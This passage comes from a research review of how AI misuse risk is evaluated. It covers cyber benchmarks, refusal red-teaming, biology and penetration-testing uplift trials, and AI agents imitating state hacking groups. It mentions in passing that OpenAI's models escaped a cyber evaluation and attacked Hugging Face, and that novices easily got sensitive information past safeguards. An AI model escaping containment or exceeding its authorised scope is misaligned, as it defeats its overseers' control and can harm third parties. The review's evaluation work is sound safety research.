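The argument also doesn't hold if a person can do the part that the model can't. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets 90% of a procedure right and fails at the last step. A pass-or-fail test scores the model zero, but a person who can do the last step has received most of what they needed.

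Gekker and colleagues, of the evaluation company Pattern Labs, say that scoring the complete task is suitable when the concern is a model acting alone. They recommend scoring each part of the task if the concern is that a model could help a human attacker. McFadyen and colleagues score the 20-hour network attack by part, measuring progress through its 32 steps.

Partial scores are more informative, but they are hard to interpret without an attacker profile. Suppose two models each complete 24 of 32 steps. If one fails only at steps that any system administrator could do, it may be far more dangerous than the other. Testers can address this by giving the model hints for the steps an attacker could manage, as Zhang suggests, but they then have to specify the attacker.

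Under the inability argument, if skilled testers fail, weaker attackers would fail too. But a success by skilled testers doesn't tell us much about weaker attackers, because some of the skill may have been the testers' own. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model would help an amateur, an expert or both.

### Stronger models have weakened the argument

An inability argument requires tasks that the model fails, and evaluators are running out of them. In May 2026 AISI reported that, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which would take a person up to 12 hours. AISI could tell that the models had reached the level of these tasks, but its estimate of how far above that level they were was very uncertain.

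METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had the same problem when testing software and research skills rather than misuse. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on trends and on information from Anthropic, because the tasks alone no longer supported a conclusion.

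In a September test that simulated influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated targets instead of real people.

Saturation also makes generic tests less useful for comparing models, which is one of their attractions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked similar on several benchmarks where scores were close to the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a security weakness. The difference became visible on newer, harder benchmarks.

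Harder tests may carry risks. After OpenAI's models escaped from a cyber evaluation in July 2026, CSIS argued that tests should not perfectly reproduce real networks, laboratories or military systems. If evaluators follow that advice, they will have to leave out some conditions that a determined attacker would exploit.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. Anthropic still makes an inability argument for novel biological weapons. But once a model can do the dangerous tasks, a developer has to show that its safeguards will keep attackers from using it, which Shah and colleagues call a control safety case. Anthropic relies on such safeguards for the general release of Claude Fable 5.2.

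### From a high score to actual risk

If models keep passing, evaluators need a way to decide which successes matter. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a capability score isn't enough to decide this. They divide risk assessment in the usual way, into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating how much damage it will do. A benchmark covers the first step. It also covers part of the second, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it leaves out most of the rest of the assessment.

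They suggest that whether attackers adopt a tool depends on whether it cuts costs, allows many more attacks at once, requires little skill and helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before. A criminal business may care mostly about cost and an amateur about ease of use, so the same model can appeal to one and not the other.

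Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, to show that a model's skill at a task may not lead to more attacks. Models write such messages well, yet FBI figures showed no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count of phishing fell suddenly after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email probably wasn't what held attackers back. They also mention an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that some scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. If so, a benchmark that rewards fluent emails would measure the wrong skill.

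This is good evidence that a capability doesn't automatically produce more attacks, but it covers a short period. Reported totals are also a poor measure of whether individual messages became more effective. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology.

Their own case study tests models as assistants to a hacker. They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical jobs based on ATT&CK techniques. Each request had a neutral version, worded as a programmer might ask it, and a version that stated the malicious aim. The first three columns below show how often each model complied with both versions and with 40 openly malicious requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark. The last column shows how often it answered the neutral requests correctly.

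| Model | HarmBench requests | Malicious aim stated | Neutral wording | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate, even though the models complied with more than 90% of the neutral requests overall and often gave useful answers. They judge that such help speeds up learning and the use of known techniques but doesn't cut costs much, allow attacks on a far larger scale or let complete novices carry out a whole attack.

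The rating is reasonable for those models, but it is a judgment. The study had no participants, so it didn't test the claim that novices would still fail. The requests also left out several stages of an attack, including the first break-in, and the models date from 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say they would be more concerned if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate on the same requests. The benchmark is public, so other researchers can check whether this has happened.

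### A recent test of refusals

The differences between the columns show how much a refusal test depends on wording, which matters for a larger test that Scale AI ran in September 2026 and published in November. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports the results for six models on 1,849 human-written prompts, which covered eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the testing is needed.

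Another language model judged the answers, recording a violation when one was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of prompts. All the closed frontier models were below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

The test is well suited to comparing models, since each received the same prompts, but it is much less informative about attackers. Each prompt was a single message, but Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also recommend testing a model as a coding agent, because attackers use it that way. A rate below 1% doesn't mean that fewer than 1% of attackers would succeed, because a person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or try another model.

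The 44% figure has limits too. An answer can be specific enough to act on and still be wrong, as about half the answers were in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's study. How dangerous an answer is also depends on who receives it. Oathout and colleagues grade an answer's severity partly by what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets only an explanation still has to write the code, which is a serious obstacle for a beginner but may be a small one for a professional.

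### Starting from the decision

Gekker and colleagues think evaluators often choose tasks too early. They recommend first identifying the decision the test will inform, then the threats relevant to that decision, then the capability that would make a critical difference to an attacker. The last step before building the test is for experts to agree on the level at which that capability becomes dangerous, so that they don't argue about it after seeing the results.

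In the main example, an official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system is worried about software developers who work at critical infrastructure sites. These developers can already program and know their employer's systems, so the test doesn't need to cover those skills or research on the target from outside. They lack the ability to carry out a cyberattack from within, so the evaluators test for that and set the danger level at success in 10% of attempts.

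This process would prevent some common mistakes. Gekker and colleagues point out that evaluators have repeatedly used tasks from a student hacking competition, some of which are general computing puzzles with little connection to security, so a high score on those puzzles doesn't indicate danger. Other tests cut off the model's internet access for safety, although most real attackers have it. Gekker and colleagues base their advice on experience and haven't tested whether evaluations designed this way lead to better decisions.

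CSIS asks for even more context. Its account of ladders and gates, which it calls the "distance to harm", leads to six things that an evaluation should measure:

- the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible;
- the attacker, and what that attacker already has;
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens;
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
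- the human help and physical constraints that remain;
- any benefit to defenders from the same capability.

A benchmark alone provides very little of this. CSIS illustrates the difference with research from August 2026 in which scientists used AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They generated thousands of candidate genomes, made and tested nearly 300, and obtained 16 that worked. This is a remarkable demonstration of capability, but the scientists were experts who used specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so it is much better evidence of what well-equipped laboratories can do than of what amateurs can do.

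The list helps evaluators check what a test has left out, but CSIS doesn't explain how to measure how far an attacker still has to go. It recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop the test protocols with other agencies and independent experts. Until those protocols exist, two evaluators could agree on all six points and still disagree about how close an attacker is.

### The case for leaving the attacker open

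Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves present the best defence of generic tests. Nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, because a change in technology or circumstances can suddenly make an unattractive method practical. Broad testing gives early warning of what models can do, including things no one had thought to worry about. They accept that their own list of factors is probably missing some crucial ones, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow.

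That reply justifies spending more effort on likely threats, but it doesn't justify dropping the broad tests, especially when they take so few resources. A profile can also be wrong without the evaluators noticing. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the evaluators leave out research on the target because they expect an insider. If the attacker turns out to be an outsider, the test will have omitted research that the attacker needed. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that listing every threat in advance is often not feasible, and suggest revising the list as the tests develop.

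Some threats, such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, don't fit any human profile. Tests of what a model can do unaided are more relevant to these threats, whoever or whatever sets the goal.

Falling prices are another reason to test at the strongest level available. AISI expects large computing budgets to become more accessible as the price per token falls, so a result that only a wealthy attacker could reproduce today may be within an amateur's means later. For an open-weight model, which the developer can't withdraw, this is a strong reason to test well beyond the budgets of today's likely attackers.

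Generic tests can also serve several attacker profiles if evaluators publish more than one number. AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how success changes with the computing budget. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A reader worried about an attacker with $1,000 could then look up roughly what that money would buy, even if the testers hadn't chosen that attacker beforehand. The curve wouldn't show whether the attacker could set up the agent or use what it produced.

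## Uplift studies: whom the human participants stand for

A human uplift trial compares two groups of volunteers, one that can use a model and one that can't. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, which makes the groups roughly alike in other respects. If one group does much better, the model is therefore the likely reason. Strictly, the result applies only to those volunteers, that task and that model. Anyone who extends it to an attacker assumes that the volunteers are a reasonable substitute for one.

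Early trials mostly asked volunteers for written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them, including two published in 2024. RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, but there were only 15 teams. OpenAI made a similar comparison using GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students. Any benefit was mild at most, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. Both results are dated, because the models are now several generations old. Neither trial included laboratory work, so neither tested whether anyone could have carried out a plan.

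### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts. The researchers set the goals but provided no instructions for reaching them. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally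 screen for dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to a group.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models greatly reducing the completion rate to more than doubling it. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. On one basic skill, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence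 than the planned comparison.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A very large effect is nevertheless unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold uplift is well above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. But at 2.62 times the control group's rate, about 17% of novices would still finish, which isn't reassuring if many people try.

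It is less clear why the models helped so little. Beginners may lack hands-on skill that no text can convey, or the models may have given bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on choosing the right components for one of the tasks, a step that participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the correct components but only 12 of them completed the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

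However, many of the 56 had requested several components, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded at the practical stage, whereas the original figures implied a rate of 21%. The true rate for novices may be lower than 41%, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, bad advice clearly explains some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what the same novices could do today.

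### Novices at a keyboard

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in the same month in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (The lead author is a different Zhang from the one who wrote the taxonomy of attackers.) The researchers gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with no laboratory work. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

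The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. About 90% of these novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The comparison with experts is not quite fair, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had what the study calls ample time. Some novices had experience evaluating language models, so they were probably better at using AI than most people without biology training. A few novices found test questions online. These problems might explain part of the fourfold gain, but probably not most of it.

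Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested a much larger sample of 527 people on planning attacks with all four types of CBRN weapon. Except in the nuclear scenario, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. Each received about a page on an imagined attacker's life, motives and path to extremism, and a budget of $75,000 in the nuclear scenario or $7,500 in the others. One group planned with an unreleased model from the start, and another had only the internet. A third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

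The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant after correction, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons. The developers then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Yet the graders judged much of the model's instruction to be at expert level, from 19% for biological weapons to 69% for chemical ones. A model can evidently explain a subject well without adding much to what people could find on the internet in the same few hours. The grades are also uncertain. For the biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while experts in terrorist operations put it at 25%.

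Small trials can be almost impossible to interpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus. Ten used Beam, which Reflection had not yet released, and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but 17 of the 20 novices scored zero, so the difference comes entirely from the other three. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available. The trial doesn't measure uplift over the internet alone, because neither group worked without a model.

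### Why novices gained so much in one trial and so little in another

Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used overlapping sets of models from mid-2025, so differences between models can't explain much of the gap between their results. The difference in tasks explains it better. On a written test, a novice can submit the model's answer without understanding it, and in Zhang and colleagues' trial the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. In a laboratory, the person has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it to the model and fix it by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

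Scoring may also matter. Zhang and colleagues used many questions with definite right answers, which reward precise knowledge. Gupta and colleagues told their graders not to penalise a brief plan if its writer could probably have added the detail given more time. This is fair to people with limited time, but it could hide some of a model's advantage, because models supply detail easily.

More time doesn't necessarily produce more uplift, since the control group also learns. If a model mainly speeds up learning, its benefit could be large after one week and much smaller after eight weeks. The six-day head start on the basic laboratory skill fits this explanation. An attacker in a hurry might then gain more from the model than a patient one, even though the patient one is more likely to succeed.

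Training also affects the result. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had access to a model never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. Most of the specialists McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that a study meant to measure the most a model could contribute should use participants who are trained or already familiar with AI. But it isn't certain how much training would help. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to master the basic skill.

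Training participants changes the attacker they represent from someone just starting to use a model to someone who has already learned to get good answers from it. McCaslin and colleagues add that a test of maximum performance may require models without safeguards, or help in getting around them, which assumes an even more capable attacker.

### Penetration testers with and without an AI agent

Cyber trials can be more realistic than biological ones, because participants can carry out a complete attack on a practice network without hurting anyone. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 40 people, matched in 20 pairs mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). In each pair, one randomly chosen person could use Claude Code, an AI coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.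 Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, and experts scored each weakness found by its severity.

People with the agent scored 65.95 points on average, compared with 26.75 for those without it, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Such a result would very rarely occur by chance. The agent also helped people get deeper into the network, since 13 of the 20 people with it found weaknesses on internal machines, as did 3 of the 20 without it. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, and the group without AI found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the other group reported.

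All 40 participants, including the 20 without AI, broke into the outer part of the network, so they were not the complete beginners whom many safety policies describe. They most resemble a lone hacker with some experience and a day to spend on the attack. The trial is good evidence that an easily available model can help such attackers a great deal.

Participants also had to stay within a permitted set of targets. Fifteen of those with the agent went outside it at least once, compared with two of those without. This is a serious fault in a professional tester, but criminals have no such rule, so it may have held participants back more than a real attacker would be. The scoring also rewards finding many weaknesses, whereas a thief may need only one good way in.

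Evidence about beginners is much thinner. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one of themselves, an undergraduate, for almost a year as she used an AI agent on challenges from hacking competitions. They concluded that the agent made it easier to start by giving her an overview and some structure. But she had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. The study is a useful account of how one person learned, but it can't show how much the agent would help beginners in general.

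### What volunteers cannot stand in for

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. Seven of the 16 trials they discussed concerned misuse by an attacker. The interviewees pointed out that researchers can't recruit malicious or highly capable attackers, so they rely on students, professionals or other experts, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from those of attackers. The table shows what this means for the four larger trials.

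| Trial | Closest attacker | What participants had that the attacker might lack | What the attacker might have that participants lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A student working alone, with little laboratory experience | A fully equipped laboratory, supplies on site and no need to hide | Help from other people, study outside the sessions and more than eight weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | A person without biology training, in many cases a programmer | A clearly defined problem | A free choice of problem and no time limit |
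| Gupta and colleagues | A lone extremist who has taken a few relevant courses | A ready-made scenario, a sample plan and facilitators to keep them working | Weeks or months to plan, where participants had six to ten hours |
| Yu and colleagues | A lone hacker with some experience | A practice network and no risk of arrest | More than eight hours and a free choice of target |

Some of the differences in the table can make a trial overstate the danger, while others can make it understate the danger. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that might stop many attackers before they began. They also blocked email and messaging, so participants couldn't ask an acquaintance with laboratory experience for help, as an attacker might.

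Motive is probably the hardest thing for participants to imitate. Gupta and colleagues' one-page biographies may help a student imagine an attacker's choices, but they can't make the student willing to spend months on a plan that keeps failing. Facilitators kept participants working for a day or two, and pay serves a similar purpose in longer trials.

Persistent people may get more out of a model, judging by Hong and colleagues' results. A sixth of their participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who kept attending, 80% of those with models mastered the basic skill, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The evidence is weak because the researchers looked at several tasks, and the people who stayed in one group may have differed from those who stayed in the other.

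An attacker who has to work in secret can't openly order supplies, ask a colleague for advice or explain a strange result to a supervisor. This could make a model more valuable, since it offers advice without involving another person, or less useful, if the attacker fears that the company running it will notice the conversation. None of the four trials tested either effect.

A trial also covers only some of the ways to cause a harm. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. The models can also change during a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 after six weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result describes a changing set of models. Control groups can cheat. Only four people in the laboratory trial's control group reported occasional use of AI, and leaving them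 out did not change the conclusions.

### How to measure harmful uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should routinely measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, because benchmarks and red-teaming rarely show this. They recommend comparing three conditions, which are people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They express uplift as a ratio:

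U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A value of 1 means no change, and a value of 5 means people do five times as well. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the joint performance of people and the model by the better of their separate performances to find out whether the two achieve more together than either does alone.

Yu and colleagues' trial shows why the third condition is useful. The researchers also had the agent attack the network alone, and it scored 76, more than the average for people using it. The people added nothing by score, but they did help the agent get deeper into the network. Thirteen of the 20 people working with it got into an internal machine, which it never did alone. The agent ran alone only once, though, so the comparison is weak.

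The ratio is easy to understand but depends on which outcome the researchers choose. In the same trial, U is about 2.5 for the average score and 4.3 for the share of people who reached internal machines. The ratio also doesn't show the starting rate. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the second produces a far larger number of capable attackers.

Low success rates make the ratio unstable. If two more people with models had completed the core laboratory tasks, U would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has created a new capability. That is reasonable if the task is impossible without help, but a small control group could easily have no successes by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of ten will have no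 successes about 60% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that in a safety test, missing a real effect is worse than reporting a false one, whereas most researchers worry more about false ones. They therefore recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and they oppose relying only on strict corrections for multiple comparisons. By these standards, Gupta and colleagues' finding of no material uplift for three types of weapon is less reassuring than it sounds, because they used a strict correction and required uplift to appear in both new and revised plans. But they had reason to be strict, because a study that tests dozens of measures without correction will nearly always find some effect by chance.

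When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand. Their example of an effect that would matter is a fivefold increase. Hong and colleagues' result looks fairly good against that limit, but it fails if the limit is a doubling. Somebody therefore has to decide how much uplift is too much, which depends on how many such attackers there are and how much harm each could do.

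The safe tasks in these trials also raise doubts. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on similar ones. Their example of a standard, that it explain more than a quarter of the variation, is low, and researchers could never check whether performance on a harmless task predicts success with a real weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting uplift for new models from benchmark scores, but models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks in 2025, when Hong and colleagues found little benefit in the laboratory.

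### Experts, several skill groups and longer trials

Many of these problems have partial remedies. The most obvious is to recruit experts as well as novices. Gupta and colleagues decided against it because more skilled people can already plan or carry out an attack, and because the question in most safety policies is whether a model enables people who otherwise couldn't. The first reason is doubtful, since somebody with a biology degree may never have done anything resembling weapons work. Their upper limit on education even excludes people with a completed undergraduate science degree, Anthropic's example of the attackers its lower threshold concerns.

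*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users. It argues that lone attackers mainly gain information and help with problems, while organised groups can combine that help with their members' skills and equipment. States may gain relatively less because they can already do so much, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. The argument is sensible, but the review does not base it on trial results. A trial with several skill groups could test part of it, but would need enough participants in each group.

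Trials with expert teams would be much harder to run. In reflections published by METR (2026), a co-author of the laboratory trial says that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success in original research is harder to define than success with an established procedure, and that such work needs closer oversight. The co-author thinks these problems can be solved and wants pilot studies to begin now.

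It may be impossible to recruit enough participants to represent the most capable attackers. Hong and colleagues needed about 75 people in each group, and nobody could assemble 150 comparable teams of leading specialists. After a pilot with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how a model changes what people do, rather than aim for statistical power. This directly contradicts Vaccaro and colleagues, who have the better case for novices, because researchers can recruit novices in large numbers and a description can't show that an effect is small. For expert teams, a careful description of a few cases may be the best evidence available.

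Longer trials would represent a patient attacker better, but they worsen the problem of changing models and may finish too late for the decision they were meant to inform. According to the METR post, four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and a team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than one of the well-known biology benchmarks did. The co-author proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. A developer could then tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial was alarming. As the post acknowledges, this doesn't work for a release the developer can't reverse, such as an open-weight model.

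### Attackers that no published trial represents

Published trials still cover a narrow range of attackers, and most of the participants worked alone. No published trial appears to have measured how much a current model helps any of the following:

- a state weapons programme, or a team of specialists trying to develop a new weapon;
- an organised group that divides up physical laboratory work among its members;
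- an insider who already has access to materials or systems;
- a trained scientist working alone for months, like the radicalised researcher in Zhang's taxonomy;
- a small criminal group that is good with AI but knows little about its targets;
- complete beginners in hacking, in numbers large enough for a comparison.

Older or smaller trials come close to some of these. RAND's teams planned together, using models available in the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues list a trial with 30 experts, reported by Anthropic in 2024, which found no significant uplift. Both trials used models too old to show what a group or an expert could achieve with a model released in 2026.

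Some relevant trials may be unpublished. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, because of commercial or security concerns. Only one of their interviewees worked for an AI company, so the number of unpublished trials inside the companies is unknown.

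## What happens when AI agents imitate named groups

Researchers can tell an AI agent to behave like APT29, whose members they can't recruit for an uplift trial. Agents have also made such emulation much cheaper. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns a report on a real intrusion into a working attack plan in about three minutes, for $0.35 in model fees. By comparison, they count 14 scenarios published in MITRE's evaluations library over six years. At $0.35 per plan, a tester can run the same model under several group names and see whether the name changes the results.

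### One model, five groups

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct published experiment on AI agents imitating named groups. They instructed one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to act as each of five groups. APT28 and Sandworm belong to Russian military intelligence, and APT29 is also Russian. APT41 is a Chinese state-sponsored group that also attacks for profit, and the Lazarus Group is North Korean. For each group, the model received a profile of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, based on the group's ATT&CK page, that described its aims, habits and preferred techniques.

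The agents attacked two simulated networks. One represented a technology company and had about 20 machines. The other came from a military exercise, represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, and had about 15 machines. A second AI agent defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half the runs and alias2-mini, a much smaller model, in the other half. Each combination of the five groups, two networks and two defenders had one run of about six hours, for a total of 20 runs.

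The researchers counted all ten runs on the company network as attacker wins. On the military network, they counted nine runs as successful defences and one as a draw. For the company network, the table shows how many machines the attackers took over and how many of the techniques they used appear in the group's ATT&CK profile.

| Group imitated | Machines taken from Opus 4.6 | Machines taken from alias2-mini | Techniques matching the profile |
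|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| Sandworm | 2 | 10 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus Group | 8 | 10 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

The difference between the networks is slightly less clear than it looks. A compromise required the attacker to gain control of the network's central accounts or take at least three machines. On the company network, the Sandworm imitator took only two machines from Opus 4.6 and got no further than the network's edge, yet the researchers counted this as a compromise. On the military network, another Sandworm imitator also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers counted that as a successful defence. Reclassifying one or two runs wouldn't change the main result that the network mattered far more than the attacker's name.

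### What the fidelity score measures

The percentages in the table measure fidelity, meaning how closely the agent copied the group. Across its two runs on the company network, the APT29 imitator used 41 different techniques. ATT&CK links 33 of them to APT29, either directly or through software the group uses, so the score, which specialists call precision, is 33 ÷ 41, or 80%.

Precision doesn't measure what the agent left out, so an agent that used one technique APT29 is known for and then stopped would score 100%. Recall is the share of the group's recorded techniques that the agent used. Balassone and colleagues report that their agents used only 4% to 34% of the recorded techniques that the simulated networks allowed.

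Choi and colleagues report both precision and recall, which can differ widely. In one example, the plan and the intrusion report shared 19 techniques, while 2 appeared only in the plan and 35 only in the report. Precision was therefore 19 ÷ 21, or 90%, but recall was 19 ÷ 54, or 35%. Over 11 reports, with five runs on each, their best model averaged 74% precision and 52% recall. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the four models tested, at 78%, but it wrote shorter plans and missed more of what the real attackers had done.

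Neither measure covers timing, skill or purpose. The APT29 profile describes operations that last months or years, but the agent had about five and a half hours. All five imitators also received the same goal of taking over as much of the network as they could. The real Sandworm is known for destroying systems and Lazarus Group for stealing money, so the shared goal removed one of the clearest differences between them. Balassone and colleagues also found no custom malware or conventional attempts to hide, although some of these groups are best known for these techniques.

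The paper concludes in its summary that the imitations are good enough to be mistaken for the real groups. This is hard to reconcile with its discussion, which says that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". The low recall and lack of stealth better support the second statement. The precision figures also depend on labels the model assigned to its own actions, though a person checked those labels against the logs.

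### How much would match by chance

A score of 55% or 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the agent matched groups it wasn't imitating. Balassone and colleagues could have checked this by scoring each existing run against the other four profiles, but they don't report doing so.

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) compared the profiles of all 152 groups then in ATT&CK and found that only 52 (34%) had a technique that no other group used. The most common technique appeared in 79 profiles, but on average two groups shared only 7% of the techniques on their combined lists. If the two lists are equally long, about 13% of one group's techniques will appear on the other's. Compared with that 13%, even the Lazarus imitator's 55% would be impressive.

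But 13% is probably too low a baseline. These five groups are unusually well documented, and a longer profile matches more techniques by chance. Lazarus Group had the longest list in ATT&CK, with 92 techniques, while the average was 23. The agents also relied heavily on techniques that many groups use. In the appendix to *Synthetic APTs*, at least ten techniques appear on all five groups' lists and in the runs for all five. Those ten make up about a quarter of each imitator's techniques, and they would count as matches whichever group the agent was told to imitate. The true baseline is probably more than a quarter, since any two of the groups also share techniques that the other three lack. Some of the match may be real imitation, but the published figures don't show how much.

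The imitators behaved most alike at the start, when in all 20 runs they explored the network and tried to get in using the same few techniques. Differences between the groups appeared only later, and only on the company network, because the agents rarely got far enough on the military network to show any. Even on the company network, the imitators in eight of the ten runs improvised the same method, which none of the profiles mentions.

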